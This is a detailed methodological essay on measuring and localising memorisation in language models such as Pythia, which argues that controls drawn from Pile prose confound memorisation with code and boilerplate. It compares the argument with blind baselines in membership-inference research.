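The threshold of six comes from comparing perplexities in the 12B model. At each duplicate count, the authors used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the distance between two distributions, to compare the perplexities of memorised sequences with those of other sequences. The difference was greatest at six duplicates and almost disappeared for highly duplicated text. Perplexity is therefore a good guide to which rare sequences the model has memorised, but it is nearly useless for very common ones. Neither of the other thresholds the authors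 tried, more than one and more than ten duplicates, predicted memorisation better overall. The threshold of six is reasonable, but it marks a gradual change, so a sequence with five copies probably has much in common with one that has six.

A separate logistic regression was trained for each category to predict which candidates the 12B model had memorised. In the recollection category, a sequence with four or five copies was more likely to be memorised than one with a single copy. For recitation, further copies made hardly any difference. Rare tokens made recollection less likely, presumably because a model starts out giving them a very low probability.

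Sequences with predictable continuations were more likely to be memorised in all three categories. For recitation and recollection, so were sequences with unpredictable prompts. "Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect" attributes this to the fact that an unusual prompt often occurs before only one continuation, so the model can use the prompt to retrieve it. An unusual prompt doesn't help with reconstruction, because there the prompt has to establish the pattern.

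The finding that copies beyond the fifth hardly matter needs caution, because it conflicts with the steady rise in memorisation that Carlini and colleagues measured up to about 900 copies. The regression may have hidden the effect of additional copies. It included perplexity, which itself falls as a model sees more copies, so some of the effect could have been attributed to perplexity instead. Each numerical feature was also rescaled by its spread, and duplicate counts run into the thousands. Unless the counts were first converted to logarithms, the difference between 10 and 100 copies would have become very small. The direct measurement by Carlini and colleagues is better evidence on this point.

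The results on prompts are also inconsistent. Prashanth and colleagues say in their introduction that predictable prompts help recitation, but in their regression unpredictable prompts help instead. Both could be true. Predictable prompts tend to come before predictable continuations, so they may be associated with more memorisation overall but with less once the regression controls for how predictable the continuation is. The paper does not discuss the discrepancy.

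### Guessing

Dentan and colleagues argue that a model guesses many of the sequences on Pythia's list using its general ability to predict text. They propose replacing the three categories with two: Guess, for memorised sequences whose continuation is largely predictable from the prompt, and Recall, for the rest.

The Guess category includes every sequence that passes the repeating or incrementing test, whatever its duplicate count. It also includes sequences whose prompt and continuation overlap enough according to ROUGE, a family of scores for comparing two texts. One of these scores, ROUGE-L, is based on the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, though not necessarily side by side. When both texts have the same number of words, the score is the length of that series divided by the number of words in each text. Dentan and colleagues set the threshold for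 each of their two ROUGE scores at 0.5, so roughly half of the continuation must already be present in the prompt. They also tried other thresholds between 0.1 and 0.9, but even the best fitted the model's behaviour only marginally better.

In the table of processor instructions, each entry has seven words when split at punctuation: a code, "NORMAL", the instruction's name and four more that do not change. If one entry is the prompt and the next is the continuation, five of the seven words match in order and the score is 0.71. The passage therefore counts as a guess, whereas Prashanth and colleagues class it as recollection. A paragraph of a licence seldom repeats itself this much, so most licences would count as recall.

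Dentan and colleagues based their categories on how well a classifier could distinguish them using the model's attention patterns, which show how strongly each token draws on earlier ones. They concluded that recollection is not a distinct kind of memorisation and that apparent memorisation from a few copies may be an illusion, though they do not claim this about licences. On their account, a model recalls a licence much as it would recall a string of random characters planted in its training data, and the number of copies affects only the chance of success.

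### Counterfactual memorisation

A more radical approach is to ask whether the model would have done any worse without the passage. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, proposed a measure based on this comparison. Train many models on random subsets of the corpus, then compare those that saw the passage x with those that did not. In the notation of *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026), which restates the definition, the score is

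mem(x) = E[L(A(S), x)] − E[L(A(S′), x)],

where A(S) is a model trained on a subset S that includes x, A(S′) is one trained on a subset S′ without x, L is the model's accuracy on x, and E is an average over subsets and training runs. A numbered list scores close to zero, because models can continue it whether or not they saw it.

Zhang and colleagues wanted a measure that would exclude what they call "common" memorisation, such as general knowledge. In their experiments with 400 models, according to the survey *Undesirable Memorization in Large Language Models* (Satvaty, Verberne and Turkmen, 2024), the highest scores went to unconventional text: passages in capitals, tables, bullet lists and text in several languages. Even this much stricter measure therefore selects text with unusual formatting, so researchers who use it would still need to match controls for formatting.

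Licences also score close to zero, but for a different reason. If a header appears in a thousand files, a model trained without one of them still trains on 999 copies, and it reproduces the header as well as a model trained on all thousand. Similarly, Salerno and colleagues found that StarCoder2 reproduced 38% of the licences in Java files it had never trained on. A low counterfactual score can therefore mean either that the text is predictable enough for a model to work out, as with the list of numbers, or that the model learned it from another copy, as with licences.

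Prashanth and colleagues concede that a counterfactual definition of memorisation might exclude most recitation and reconstruction, which together make up about 87% of the memorised sequences for the deduplicated 12B model. Most of that 87% is recitation, which the definition would exclude because other copies would remain in the training data, whether or not the text was predictable.

### Contextual memorisation

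Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models*, set a stricter standard for memorisation. They give the example of an English speaker and a German speaker who both learn a German paragraph by heart. The German speaker could have guessed much of it from knowing the language, so the English speaker relies more on memorisation.

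Their measure uses loss, which is lower when a model assigns a higher probability to the actual text. When a model trains repeatedly on a corpus without the passage, its loss on the passage usually falls at first, as it learns the language, and later rises, as it overfits to other text. The lowest point is the best the model can do from context alone. The passage counts as contextually memorised when a model that does train on it achieves a lower loss than that:

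score = (lowest loss without the passage − loss with the passage) / lowest loss without the passage.

The paper also defines a version of the counterfactual score that uses the loss without the passage at the same stage of training, rather than the lowest such loss. Suppose the loss without the passage fell to 0.5 and has since risen to 0.9, while the model that trains on the passage has reached 0.3. The counterfactual score is (0.9 − 0.3) / 0.9, or 0.67, and the contextual score is (0.5 − 0.3) / 0.5, or 0.40. The contextual score can never exceed the counterfactual score, because the lowest loss is no greater than the loss at any stage.

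Most of the experiments by Ghosh and colleagues used artificial languages with known grammars. When they counted a string as memorised once its loss fell below a fixed threshold, the most frequent of three strings was memorised first, after 6 rounds of training, and the others after 10 and 12. The contextual measure reversed the order. In these languages, a frequent string shares many of its grammatical rules with other strings, so a model can learn most of it from them. Licences, however, are frequent because people copy them. If every copy were removed from the Pile, a model could not work out the wording from the rules of English. The result for artificial languages therefore probably does not apply to licences.

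Applying either measure to Pythia would mean retraining it without each passage, which would take far too much compute. Researchers who insert their own sequences into training can avoid this. Ghosh and colleagues instead used a second model, OLMo-1B, to estimate how predictable Pythia's memorised text was. They sampled 10,000 sequences from the list for the deduplicated 1B model. OLMo-1B got at least 90% of the tokens right in 52.39% of them, and it matched or beat Pythia in 38.52%. They conclude that most of the listed text is predictable and so not contextually memorised.

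Their own examples cast doubt on this. The accuracies below are theirs, and the last column gives an assessment of whether anyone could produce the text without having seen it.

| Memorised text | Pythia 1B | OLMo-1B | Possible without having seen it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Lorem ipsum" repeated many times | 1.00 | 1.00 | Yes, by copying the prompt |
| Variables numbered from t30 upwards | 1.00 | 1.00 | Yes, by counting |
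| A passage from the Book of Acts | 1.00 | 1.00 | No |
| A Mozilla Public License header | 0.97 | 0.97 | No |
| A checksum in a web page | 1.00 | 1.00 | No |

The clearest case is the checksum, a long string of seemingly random characters that a browser uses to verify a downloaded script. It cannot be predicted from grammar or context, so OLMo-1B can only have reproduced it because it occurs in that model's own training text. Pythia's and OLMo-1B's corpora are different but overlap in content. For instance, licences and similar notices made up 1.38% of Leybzon's random sample of the text used to train the larger OLMo 7B. When both models reproduce a licence, it most likely occurs many times in both corpora.

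The experiment also gives little support to the conclusion that most of the list is merely predictable. Ghosh and colleagues treat OLMo-1B's accuracy as an upper bound on what Pythia could have achieved from context alone. Pythia must have memorised any text on which it beats that bound, but it may have memorised others too, because its true accuracy from context alone could be far lower. Pythia did better than OLMo-1B on the remaining 61.48% of the sequences, so on this assumption at least that share is contextually memorised. The assumption may not hold exactly, since the two models differ in more than their training text.

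The choice of second model matters a great deal. Carlini and colleagues made a similar comparison using GPT-2, which was trained on a different collection of web pages. GPT-2 exactly completed about 6% of their sample of repeated sequences from the Pile, while a GPT-Neo model of similar size completed 40%. The sequences GPT-2 completed were mostly runs of numbers, repeated tokens and common phrases, so predictable text made up perhaps a seventh of what GPT-Neo reproduced. On a random sample with much longer prompts, the largest GPT-2 completed 2% and a 6B model trained on the Pile completed 7%, so the predictable share may be higher in ordinary training text. Neither result gives a figure for Pythia's list, because the samples, models and text lengths differ.

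### The case for counting licences

Any text on the list counts as memorised under the test's definition, since the model reproduces it word for word. That may be all that matters for copyright, but a researcher looking for where a model stores text needs text that the model could reproduce only by having stored it.

Licences meet this stricter requirement. No rule generates the wording of the Mozilla Public License, and even someone who knew everything about software law would not choose the same words in the same order. A model that reproduces a paragraph of it must therefore store information about that wording in its parameters. Repetition in the training data makes the wording easier to learn, but the model still can't derive it. The same is true of scripture, web page templates and the standard phrases of court opinions. It may be less true of individual tokens, since a model that has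 stored a licence's distinctive words can predict many of the others from general patterns of English.

A model needs only a general procedure to continue counting sequences and simple repetitions, so they provide little evidence about where it stores particular passages. It makes sense to analyse them separately, including those with six or more copies in the training data, which are usually classed as recitation.

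Much of the remaining code can be predicted partly from context and partly from what the model learned in training. In the table of processor instructions, a model could copy the layout from the previous entry and add one to get the next code, but it would need to have learned that "paddusw" follows "paddusb". Similarly, a model can repeat the placeholder text "lorem ipsum" by copying it, but can continue it with "dolor sit amet" only if it has learned the phrase.

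## What goes wrong when the controls are random Pile prose?

The model reproduces the memorised sequences but not the prose controls, and the memorised sequences are also mostly code and boilerplate. Either difference can make a part of the model more active on the memorised sequences. A part that has nothing to do with memorisation can therefore produce a large and statistically significant result because it is more active on code or boilerplate.

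### Random Pile text and Pile prose

A random sample of the whole Pile is perhaps a tenth code, because GitHub supplies 7.59% of the Pile's bytes and Stack Exchange and some web pages add a little more. A sample of Pile prose, such as Wikipedia, contains almost no code. Both samples have far less code than the memorised set, which is roughly two thirds GitHub by the weighted estimate.

Take an invented example in which memorised text is 70% code and 30% prose, while the controls, from a random Pile sample, are 10% code and 90% prose. One component of the model, perhaps a single neuron, has an average activity of 2.0 on code and 0.5 on prose. These averages are the same whether or not the model has memorised the text. The component's mean activity in each group is then:

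- memorised text: 0.7 × 2.0 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 1.55
- controls: 0.1 × 2.0 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.65

The groups differ by 0.9, although memorisation has no effect on this component. With 32 sequences per group, the difference would be more than six standard errors from zero if activity varied only between code and prose. A larger sample would only make the estimate of this misleading difference more precise.

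A surface-only classifier could also separate the groups. It uses a sequence's domain (its subset, document type and formatting) and has no access to the model or its internal activity. If it labels all code as memorised and all prose as not memorised, it correctly labels 70% of the memorised sequences and 90% of the controls. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the two, is 80%.

| | Random Pile sample | Pile prose |
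|---|---|---|
| Code among the controls | 10% | 0% |
| Difference in mean activity | 0.90 | 1.05 |
| Balanced accuracy of the code detector | 80% | 85% |
| Unmemorised code available for comparison | A little | None |

Pile prose gives the larger error and makes it harder to detect. A random sample of 1,000 controls would include about 100 code sequences, and a researcher could compare the component's activity on those with its activity on memorised code. A sample of 32 would include only about three.

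### The two parts of the difference

The difference between the groups' means is the sum of a within-domain part and a composition part:

D = Σ pM(d)[mM(d) − mC(d)] + Σ [pM(d) − pC(d)]mC(d)

Both sums run over all domains d. The symbols have the following meanings:

- D is the component's mean activity on memorised sequences minus its mean activity on controls.
- d is a domain. The example has only two, code and prose.
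- pM(d) is the share of memorised sequences that belong to domain d, and pC(d) is the share of controls that do.
- mM(d) is the component's mean activity on memorised sequences in domain d, and mC(d) is its mean activity on controls in that domain.

The formula follows from the definition of a mean. The overall mean is Σ pM(d)mM(d) for memorised sequences and Σ pC(d)mC(d) for controls. If the controls had the same mix of domains as the memorised set, their mean would be Σ pM(d)mC(d). To get the two parts, we subtract the overall control mean from the memorised mean, add and subtract this third mean, and group the terms. Demographers and economists use the same decomposition, for example to ask how much of a wage gap between two groups comes from their working in different jobs.

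In the example, activity does not depend on memorisation, so mM(d) equals mC(d) in both domains and the within-domain part is zero. The composition part is (0.7 − 0.1) × 2.0 + (0.3 − 0.9) × 0.5 = 0.9, which is the whole difference.

Only the within-domain part compares memorised sequences with controls of the same kind. It can't be calculated when the controls are Pile prose, because they include no code from which to measure mC(code). The data would be equally consistent with a component that responds to code in general and one that responds only to memorised code.

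The composition part can also hide a real effect. Suppose a second component's activity is 0.5 on unmemorised code and 2.0 on unmemorised prose, and memorisation raises both by 0.9. Its mean is then 0.7 × 1.4 + 0.3 × 2.9 = 1.85 on memorised text and 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 2.0 = 1.85 on the controls. The two parts cancel, so a researcher would dismiss a component that responds strongly to memorisation.

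When memorisation has different effects in different domains, the size of each part depends on the weights. If memorisation raised the first component's activity on code from 2.0 to 2.2 and left prose unchanged, the formula would give a within-domain part of 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14. Weighting the within-domain differences by the controls' shares is equally valid and would give 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02. The first version is usually better here because it describes the effect in the text that the model memorised.

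The result also depends on how finely the researcher divides the domains. StarCoder2 reproduces licences much more readily than program logic, so memorised code probably contains more licences than unmemorised code. If "code" is a single domain, a component that responds to licences will still have a positive within-domain part. Eichin and colleagues removed code altogether because it often contained boilerplate, but this leaves a similar problem among the remaining scripture, legal citations and menus.

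### Linear probes

A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts a label from a weighted sum of the numbers in a model's internal activity. Researchers train it on some memorised sequences and controls, then test it on others. In the example, a probe that had learned only to recognise code would reach 80% balanced accuracy. Testing it on new sequences with the same mix of code and prose would not reveal the mistake, but if researchers tested it on code alone, it would label every sequence as memorised and its balanced accuracy would fall to 50%.

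Braun (2026), in *Excess Separability*, points out that a probe will use anything that separates two sets of texts. One standard safeguard he reviews is the control task, where the probe must learn randomly assigned labels. If it does nearly as well on these as on the real ones, its accuracy is weak evidence about the model. This safeguard would not catch a probe that merely detects code, because random labels have no connection with code. Braun therefore also requires comparing the probe with the strongest classifier an analyst can build from the surface differences between the sets.

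The surface difference can also affect where in the model a probe works best, which matters more for research on where memorised text is stored. In six comparisons on Pythia models, Braun trained a probe at each layer to separate two sets of texts. When the sets came from different periods, accuracy varied by up to 29.1 percentage points between layers. Across the six comparisons, accuracy tended to vary more between layers when the surface difference between the sets was larger (correlation 0.87). A peak in the middle layers may therefore show where the model most clearly represents a text's date, topic or format.

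This evidence comes from a single-author preprint and includes only six comparisons. By the usual approximation, a 95% confidence interval for the correlation would run from about 0.2 to 0.99. The finding is plausible, but the strength of the relationship is uncertain.

### Difference-of-means directions

A model's activity at one layer is a long list of numbers, or vector. Researchers often average the vectors for memorised sequences, subtract the average for controls, and treat the result as the direction in which the model represents memorisation. The decomposition applies to each number in the vector separately. If memorisation has no effect within either domain, the result in the example is

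0.6 × (mean vector for code − mean vector for prose).

This is the direction from prose to code. Researchers usually rescale a direction to a standard length, which removes the factor of 0.6. With 12% code in one group and 10% in the other, the direction would on average be the same, though random variation between sequences would make it noisier. A small imbalance is therefore enough to give the wrong direction when no real effect outweighs it.

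When memorisation has a real effect, the difference of means mixes that effect with the difference between code and prose. Suppose that memorisation shifts the activity by 0.2, at right angles to the line between prose and code, and that the mean vectors for code and prose are 1.5 apart. The difference of means then contains 0.2 from memorisation and 0.9 from the difference between code and prose, so it points about 77 degrees away from the real direction. A researcher who removed it from the model's activity to suppress memorised text would mostly interfere with how the model represents code.

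### Gradient and attention attribution

Gradient attribution estimates how much a small change to each component or parameter would affect the probability of the continuation. Attention attribution scores attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, by which tokens they draw on. Researchers can then rank components by how much more they contribute on memorised sequences than on controls.

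The averages in the example could also be attribution scores. The code component scores 0.9 higher on the memorised group. Suppose a second component scores 1.0 on all unmemorised text and 1.5 on all memorised text. Only the second component responds to memorisation, but it ranks below the code component because its scores differ by just 0.5 between the groups.

Code plausibly relies on some attention heads more than prose does. To close a bracket, a model has to find the one that opened it, and to continue a function, it often has to copy a variable name from several lines earlier. Heads that do this would tend to score higher on any code, memorised or not, so they would rank near the top when the controls are prose. If no component responded to memorisation, the ranking would reflect only how much more each component contributes on code than on prose.

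### Ablation

Ablation means disabling a component, often by setting its activity or parameters to zero, and measuring what the model can no longer do. Unlike the other methods, it provides evidence of cause and effect. If disabling a component stops the model from reproducing memorised text, the component was necessary for doing so. But it may also have been necessary for handling code in general, so researchers check for side effects on controls.

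Prose controls can hide damage to code that isn't memorised. Suppose that disabling the code component raises the model's loss by 1.0 on code and leaves it unchanged on prose, whether or not the text is memorised. Average loss then rises by 0.7 on the memorised text, which is 70% code, but doesn't change on the prose controls, so the damage appears to be limited to memorised text.

| Text used to check for side effects | Rise in loss | Apparent result |
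|---|---|---|
| Pile prose | 0 | Only memorised text suffers |
| Random Pile sample, 10% code | 0.1 | Memorised text suffers seven times as much |
| Unmemorised text, 70% code | 0.7 | Both suffer equally |
| Unmemorised code | 1.0 | Unmemorised text suffers more |

The intervention is the same in every row, and it damages the model's handling of all code. Measured on prose alone, it appears to remove only memorised text. A random Pile sample shows the damage at a tenth of its size, and a researcher might well accept a rise of 0.1 as minor.

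Prose controls cannot reveal damage to code, even if the memorised set contains no code. *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) uses 634 memorised passages from the book and web sections of OLMo's training data. Drawing controls from the same kinds of prose would largely avoid the composition error for code, but an edit aimed at such passages could still damage the model's performance on code, and only a test on code would detect that.

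Using different measures for the two groups exaggerates selectivity further. Studies often count exact reproductions of memorised text but measure average loss or accuracy on controls. If an ablation cuts the chance of getting each token right from 0.99 to 0.95 in both groups, and errors are independent, exact reproduction of a 32-token continuation falls from 72% to 19%. Accuracy on the controls falls by only four percentage points, even though the damage per token is the same.

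### The precedent in membership inference

The best-documented case of this kind of error comes from research on membership inference, which tries to determine whether a model was trained on a particular text. Researchers test their methods, called attacks, on members (texts from the training data) and non-members. A common score is the AUC, the probability that an attack ranks a random member above a random non-member. Guessing would score 0.5, and the code detector in the example would score 0.8.

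Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, tested eight published datasets using "blind" classifiers, which never query the model. Some looked only for dates, some used the words in a text without their order (a "bag of words"), and some searched for short strings much more common among members. On all eight datasets, a blind classifier scored higher than the best published attack. Five are shown here.

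| Dataset | Members | Non-members | Measure | Best attack | Blind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | Wikipedia event pages from before 2017 | Event pages from after 1 January 2023 | Members found at 5% false positives | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| BookMIA | Books that GPT-3 had memorised | Books first published in or after 2023 | AUC | 0.880 | 0.914 |
| Project Gutenberg | Books added before February 2019 | Books added later | Members found at 1% false positives | 18.8% | 55.1% |
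| LAION-MI | Mainly English image captions | Captions translated into English | Members found at 1% false positives | 2.5% | 8.9% |
| arXiv, one month each | Papers from February 2023 | Papers from March 2023 | Members found at 1% false positives | 2.5% | 2.7% |

The Gutenberg dataset has the problem most like the one with Pythia's list. Its creators had restricted both groups to books published between 1850 and 1910, so that the age of the language would not reveal which books were members. But Project Gutenberg had changed the standard preface it adds to each book. Links ended in ".htm" in older files and ".html" in newer ones, and a blind classifier could exploit such details. A blind classifier that used only the words of the books still identified 16.6% of members at the same false positive rate.

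LAION-MI had gone further by selecting captions that were hard for a classifier to tell apart on average. A few unusual characters still identified some members, including a type of space that the translation software never produced. Groups can therefore match well on average and still differ in their most distinctive examples.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the attacks, because Das and colleagues trained their word-based classifiers on labelled members and non-members from each dataset, which many attacks do not require. The classifiers' lead on the arXiv dataset is also too small to mean much. But if a blind classifier can even match an attack without consulting the model, the attack's score is not evidence that the model has retained anything about the text.

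Other researchers have found the same problem in other datasets. *SoK* (2024) reports that a bag-of-words classifier beat chance on every available text dataset collected after the model was trained. On WikiMIA, the most useful words were mostly years. *FiMMIA* (2025) found severe differences between the groups in most of the newer text and image benchmarks in its sample.

### Pythia and the Pile

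In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) ran five attacks on Pythia itself, using 1,000 members from the Pile's training set and 1,000 non-members from its test set for each of seven subsets. Members and non-members came from the same sources and period, so the groups were much more alike than in the datasets above. On the deduplicated models, GitHub was the only subset where any attack reached an AUC of 0.6.

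The researchers then replaced the Wikipedia non-members with articles created from August 2023 onwards. The best attack's score on the 12B model rose from 0.579 to 0.796. The model and the members' source had not changed, so the newer non-members account for the improvement.

Another experiment used only non-members that shared at most 20% of their seven-word strings with the training data. On GitHub, the AUC of one attack rose from 0.690 to 0.908, and on PubMed Central another rose from 0.512 to 0.792. The filter was meant to make non-membership less ambiguous, but it also selected texts unlike the training data.

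Boilerplate probably explains why GitHub stood out even before this step. Duan and colleagues had already discarded test documents that shared more than 80% of their 13-word strings with the training data. Ordinary code files overlap heavily because of copyright notices, function definitions and HTML tags, so the filter tended to leave unusual GitHub files as non-members, while the members remained typical. They suspect that this difference, rather than any special vulnerability of code, produced the higher scores.

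Discarding controls that the model completes after a longer prompt makes it more certain that the remaining controls are unmemorised. But it probably also removes licences and page templates from the control group, while leaving them in the memorised group.

*Context-Aware Membership Inference Attacks against Pre-trained Large Language Models* (Chang, Shahin Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2024) later measured how well a blind classifier performs on the data with the 20% filter. The AUCs below are for the deduplicated 70M model. The simple attack uses only the model's loss, and the new one uses a trained combination of several features of the loss.

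| Pile subset | Blind classifier | Simple loss attack | New attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| DM Mathematics | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| ArXiv | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| PubMed Central | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Hacker News | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| Pile-CC | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.51 |

On GitHub, a blind classifier, which had only the words, did as well as an attack that used the model's loss. The attacks do best on the subsets where the blind classifier also does well, which suggests that they depend at least partly on differences between the groups. They may not depend entirely on those differences, because with only 1% false positives allowed, the new attack found 53% of GitHub members and the blind classifier found none. But the blind classifier was very simple, and a better one might have found some.

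### Later replies

Removing duplicates can itself make the groups differ, even when the original split was random. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a rare document with one duplicate. If both copies fall in the training set, deduplication leaves one. If both fall in the test set, and the researcher checks that set only against the training data, both remain. The two sets then have different proportions of duplicated text.

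Wang and colleagues avoided this by using Pythia's fixed training order. They took a deduplicated model at step 97,000 of 143,000 and compared text from before that point with text from after it. Because the order was random, the two groups should differ only in whether the model had seen them. Four blind classifiers scored between 0.490 and 0.505. Six attacks on models from 70M to 2.8B scored between 0.487 and 0.513, and none was significantly better than chance.

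This result is strong evidence that such attacks detect little in typical Pile text. But the standard errors are about 0.013, so the true AUC could be as high as roughly 0.54, and the authors accept that attacks may still work on particular subsets such as GitHub.

*Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes and Shumailov, 2025) shows that a real but modest membership signal exists. Its attack trains many comparison models, so it needs much more compute than the earlier attacks. It succeeded against models of up to 1B parameters, but the AUC stayed below 0.7 in practical settings. The earlier studies were therefore reasonable to look for a signal, but they credited their attacks with detecting far more than they had.

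Researchers can measure the effect of a mismatch by creating one deliberately. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) provides a benchmark whose members and non-members match in text quality, date and wording. A second version keeps the same non-members but replaces the members with a random sample that matches them only in number and length. If an attack does much better on the second version, the mismatch is the likely reason.

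Methods that read a model's internal activity can have the same problem. Braun describes a probe by Liu and colleagues that scored 0.698 on WikiMIA with Pythia 2.8B, compared with 0.655 for the best earlier attack. The probe was also tested on models that other researchers had deliberately trained on test questions, with both groups drawn from the same dataset. There it scored only 0.540 for questions the model had seen once and 0.519 for those seen twice. The date difference between WikiMIA's two groups is the obvious candidate for the cause of this drop, but it may not explain all of it, because the models and texts also differ between the tests.

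### Limits of the parallel

Membership inference compares text from the training data with text from outside it. Memorised sequences and their controls both come from the training data, usually from the same corpus and period, so a date cut-off like the one that undermined WikiMIA is unlikely to separate them.

Researchers cannot randomly assign which Pile sequences Pythia memorises, as they can assign texts to a training or test set. Random assignment would make the groups alike except for membership and chance variation. Repetition and predictable formatting help to cause memorisation, so the memorised sequences will differ from a random sample of the Pile, however carefully it is drawn. Controls therefore have to be chosen to resemble the memorised sequences.

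A high score for a blind classifier also means different things in the two fields. In membership inference, it can leave no reason to believe that the model retains any trace of the text. For Pythia, the 32-token test has already shown that the model reproduces one group and not the other, so its internal activity must differ between the groups by the time it produces the continuation. It is still unclear whether the components a study has identified account for that difference or merely respond to code.

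## Which published findings may reflect code rather than memorisation?

The finding most open to this doubt is that memorised text depends especially on a model's lower layers, those nearest the input. *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models* (Stoehr, Gordon and colleagues, 2024) reported this for GPT-Neo 125M, a small model trained on the Pile, but more than half of the memorised passages it studied were probably code. Eichin and colleagues later filtered code out of their Pythia sequences and still found the lower layers most involved, so code is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

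Two other studies are relevant. Dentan and colleagues trained classifiers on Pythia's attention patterns. Chen, Han and Miyao (March 2026), whose *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels* supplied the counts by Pile subset, also disabled attention heads one at a time. None of the four studies matched memorised sequences with controls from the same subset.

| Study | Models | Memorised texts | Controls | Treatment of code |
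|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stoehr and colleagues | GPT-Neo 125M | 442 | 12,422 | Kept, after a keyword filter |
| Dentan and colleagues | Pythia 2.8B, 6.9B and 12B | 6,000 per class | 6,000 | Kept |
| Chen and colleagues | Pythia and five other series | Up to 10,000 per domain | None for the head experiment | Each domain analysed separately |
| Eichin and colleagues | Pythia, 160M to 6.9B | 64 per model | 64 per model | Filtered out |

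### Lower-layer gradients in GPT-Neo

Stoehr and colleagues gave the model the first 50 tokens of each 100-token passage and counted how many of the next 50 it got right before its first mistake. The 442 passages with a perfect score formed the memorised set, and the 12,422 with a score of 10 or less were the controls. They left out the 586 passages in between.

The passages came from a sample of the Pile assembled by Carlini and colleagues. Before dividing it into two groups, the researchers removed passages containing any of ten words that were unusually common in it, including "license", "copyright", "software" and "href". They also removed passages in which fewer than half the tokens were distinct, which were mostly blank space. Most licences were therefore missing from both groups, but other boilerplate remained. The paper includes five representative memorised passages: two fragments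 of web page code, two newsletter sign-up forms and a notice about baseball trademarks.

The researchers also considered dividing the passages by likelihood, the probability the model assigned to each continuation. The results largely agreed with the division by exact match, but likelihood gave "less diverse, even more code-based examples". The researchers suspected that models assign code a higher probability because it has fewer plausible alternatives at each point. The words "even more" suggest that the exact-match set already contained a lot of code.

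To find the parameters involved in memorisation, the paper used gradient attribution on 50 memorised passages and 50 controls, recording the largest gradient in each component of each layer. Gradients were larger overall for the controls, to which the model assigned lower probability. The abstract describes the lower-layer gradients as larger for memorised passages than for controls, but a figure caption describes them as smaller. The safest interpretation is that the lower layers account for a larger share of the total gradient in memorised passages.

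The researchers then looked for parameters they could change to make memorised passages less likely without altering the model's predictions on the controls. Attention head 2 in layer 1 (the second layer, since they count from zero) stood out. When they adjusted only the 0.1% of parameters with the largest gradients, the model stopped reproducing memorised passages. This worked at least as well as adjusting every parameter and changed predictions on the controls less, whereas adjusting a random 0.1% had little effect.

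Dentan and colleagues later examined this dataset and found that 54% of the samples were code. They do not say whether the samples were the 442 memorised passages or all 13,450 in the pool. Stoehr and colleagues mention publishing the memorised passages with their program, so the figure most likely refers to those, which would make about 239 of them code.

If 54% is the share of code among memorised passages, the share among the controls is unknown and could be far lower. If it is the share in the whole pool, at least half of the controls must also be code, because memorised passages make up only 3% of the pool. The two groups could still contain different proportions of code, but more than 6,000 passages of unmemorised code would be available for comparison.

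The controls were probably a better match than random Pile prose, since they came from the same pool and had passed the same filter. But the cut-off for controls made the match worse, because a passage qualified only if the model made a mistake within the first eleven tokens, which is less likely for predictable text such as code and page templates.

Dentan and colleagues attribute the lower-layer result to the regular syntax of code, which creates simple links between a prompt and its continuation. They did not test this by recalculating the gradients without code. Their explanation is plausible, and a difference in composition could account for several of the original results:

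- **The gradual change in gradients.** The pattern shifted smoothly as the number of correct tokens rose from under 10 to 50. This is what we would expect if it reflected memorisation, but the share of code and boilerplate probably rises with the number of correct tokens as well.
- **The targeted adjustment.** The method selects parameters that affect one group of texts and spare the other. If one group were mostly code and the other mostly prose, it would tend to select parameters that matter for code. Testing the adjusted model on unmemorised code would have shown whether this had happened.
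- **Resistance to changes in the prompt.** Replacing one prompt token with a random one disrupted the model's continuation less for memorised passages than for controls. Stoehr and colleagues suggest that memorised text is more firmly fixed in the model. But if code has few plausible alternatives, as they also suggest, a changed token would be less likely to divert the model from it.

When the model was about to produce its first new token, head 2 attended most to the rarest tokens in the prompt. Its attention to a token had a correlation of −0.97 with how common the token was. But the researchers calculated this over every passage in the pool, 97% of which the model had not memorised, so the head attends to rare tokens in text generally. That may well help a model recognise a passage it has stored, as the researchers propose, but it could equally help with unfamiliar code, where rare tokens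 are often names that the program uses again a few lines later.

### Attention patterns in Pythia

Dentan and colleagues used attention maps, which are grids recording a head's attention between the tokens of a 64-token sequence. They combined the heads in each layer, which gave 36 grids per sequence for the 12B model. They then trained convolutional neural networks, often used to classify images, to sort the sequences into classes based on these grids. If a scheme's classes correspond to real differences in how the model uses attention, the networks should be able to tell them apart.

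They tried 54 schemes, each with one non-memorised class and two or three memorised classes. For every class they drew 4,000 sequences for training and 2,000 for testing, and they repeated the test with three model sizes and eight versions of the classifier. They ranked each scheme by its F1 score on the class where it scored lowest. F1 is high only when a classifier correctly labels most members of a class and rarely gives that label to other sequences.

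| Memorised classes | Total classes | Minimum F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Guess; the rest | 3 | 89.0% |
| Reconstruction; the rest | 3 | 87.7% |
| Code; the rest | 3 | 75.6% |
| Fewer copies (threshold of 50); code; the rest | 4 | 72.8% |
| Recitation; reconstruction; recollection | 4 | 64.7% |

The first row is Dentan and colleagues' division of memorised text into Guess, for predictable continuations, and Recall. Part of its lead over the older categories comes from having three classes instead of four, which makes the task easier. Rescaled so that 0% is chance and 100% is perfect, the scores of 89.0% and 64.7% become 84% and 53%, so a large gap remains. The broader definition of Guess explains little of the gap, since the simpler reconstruction rule scores almost as well. Most of the improvement comes from no longer dividing sequences by duplicate count.

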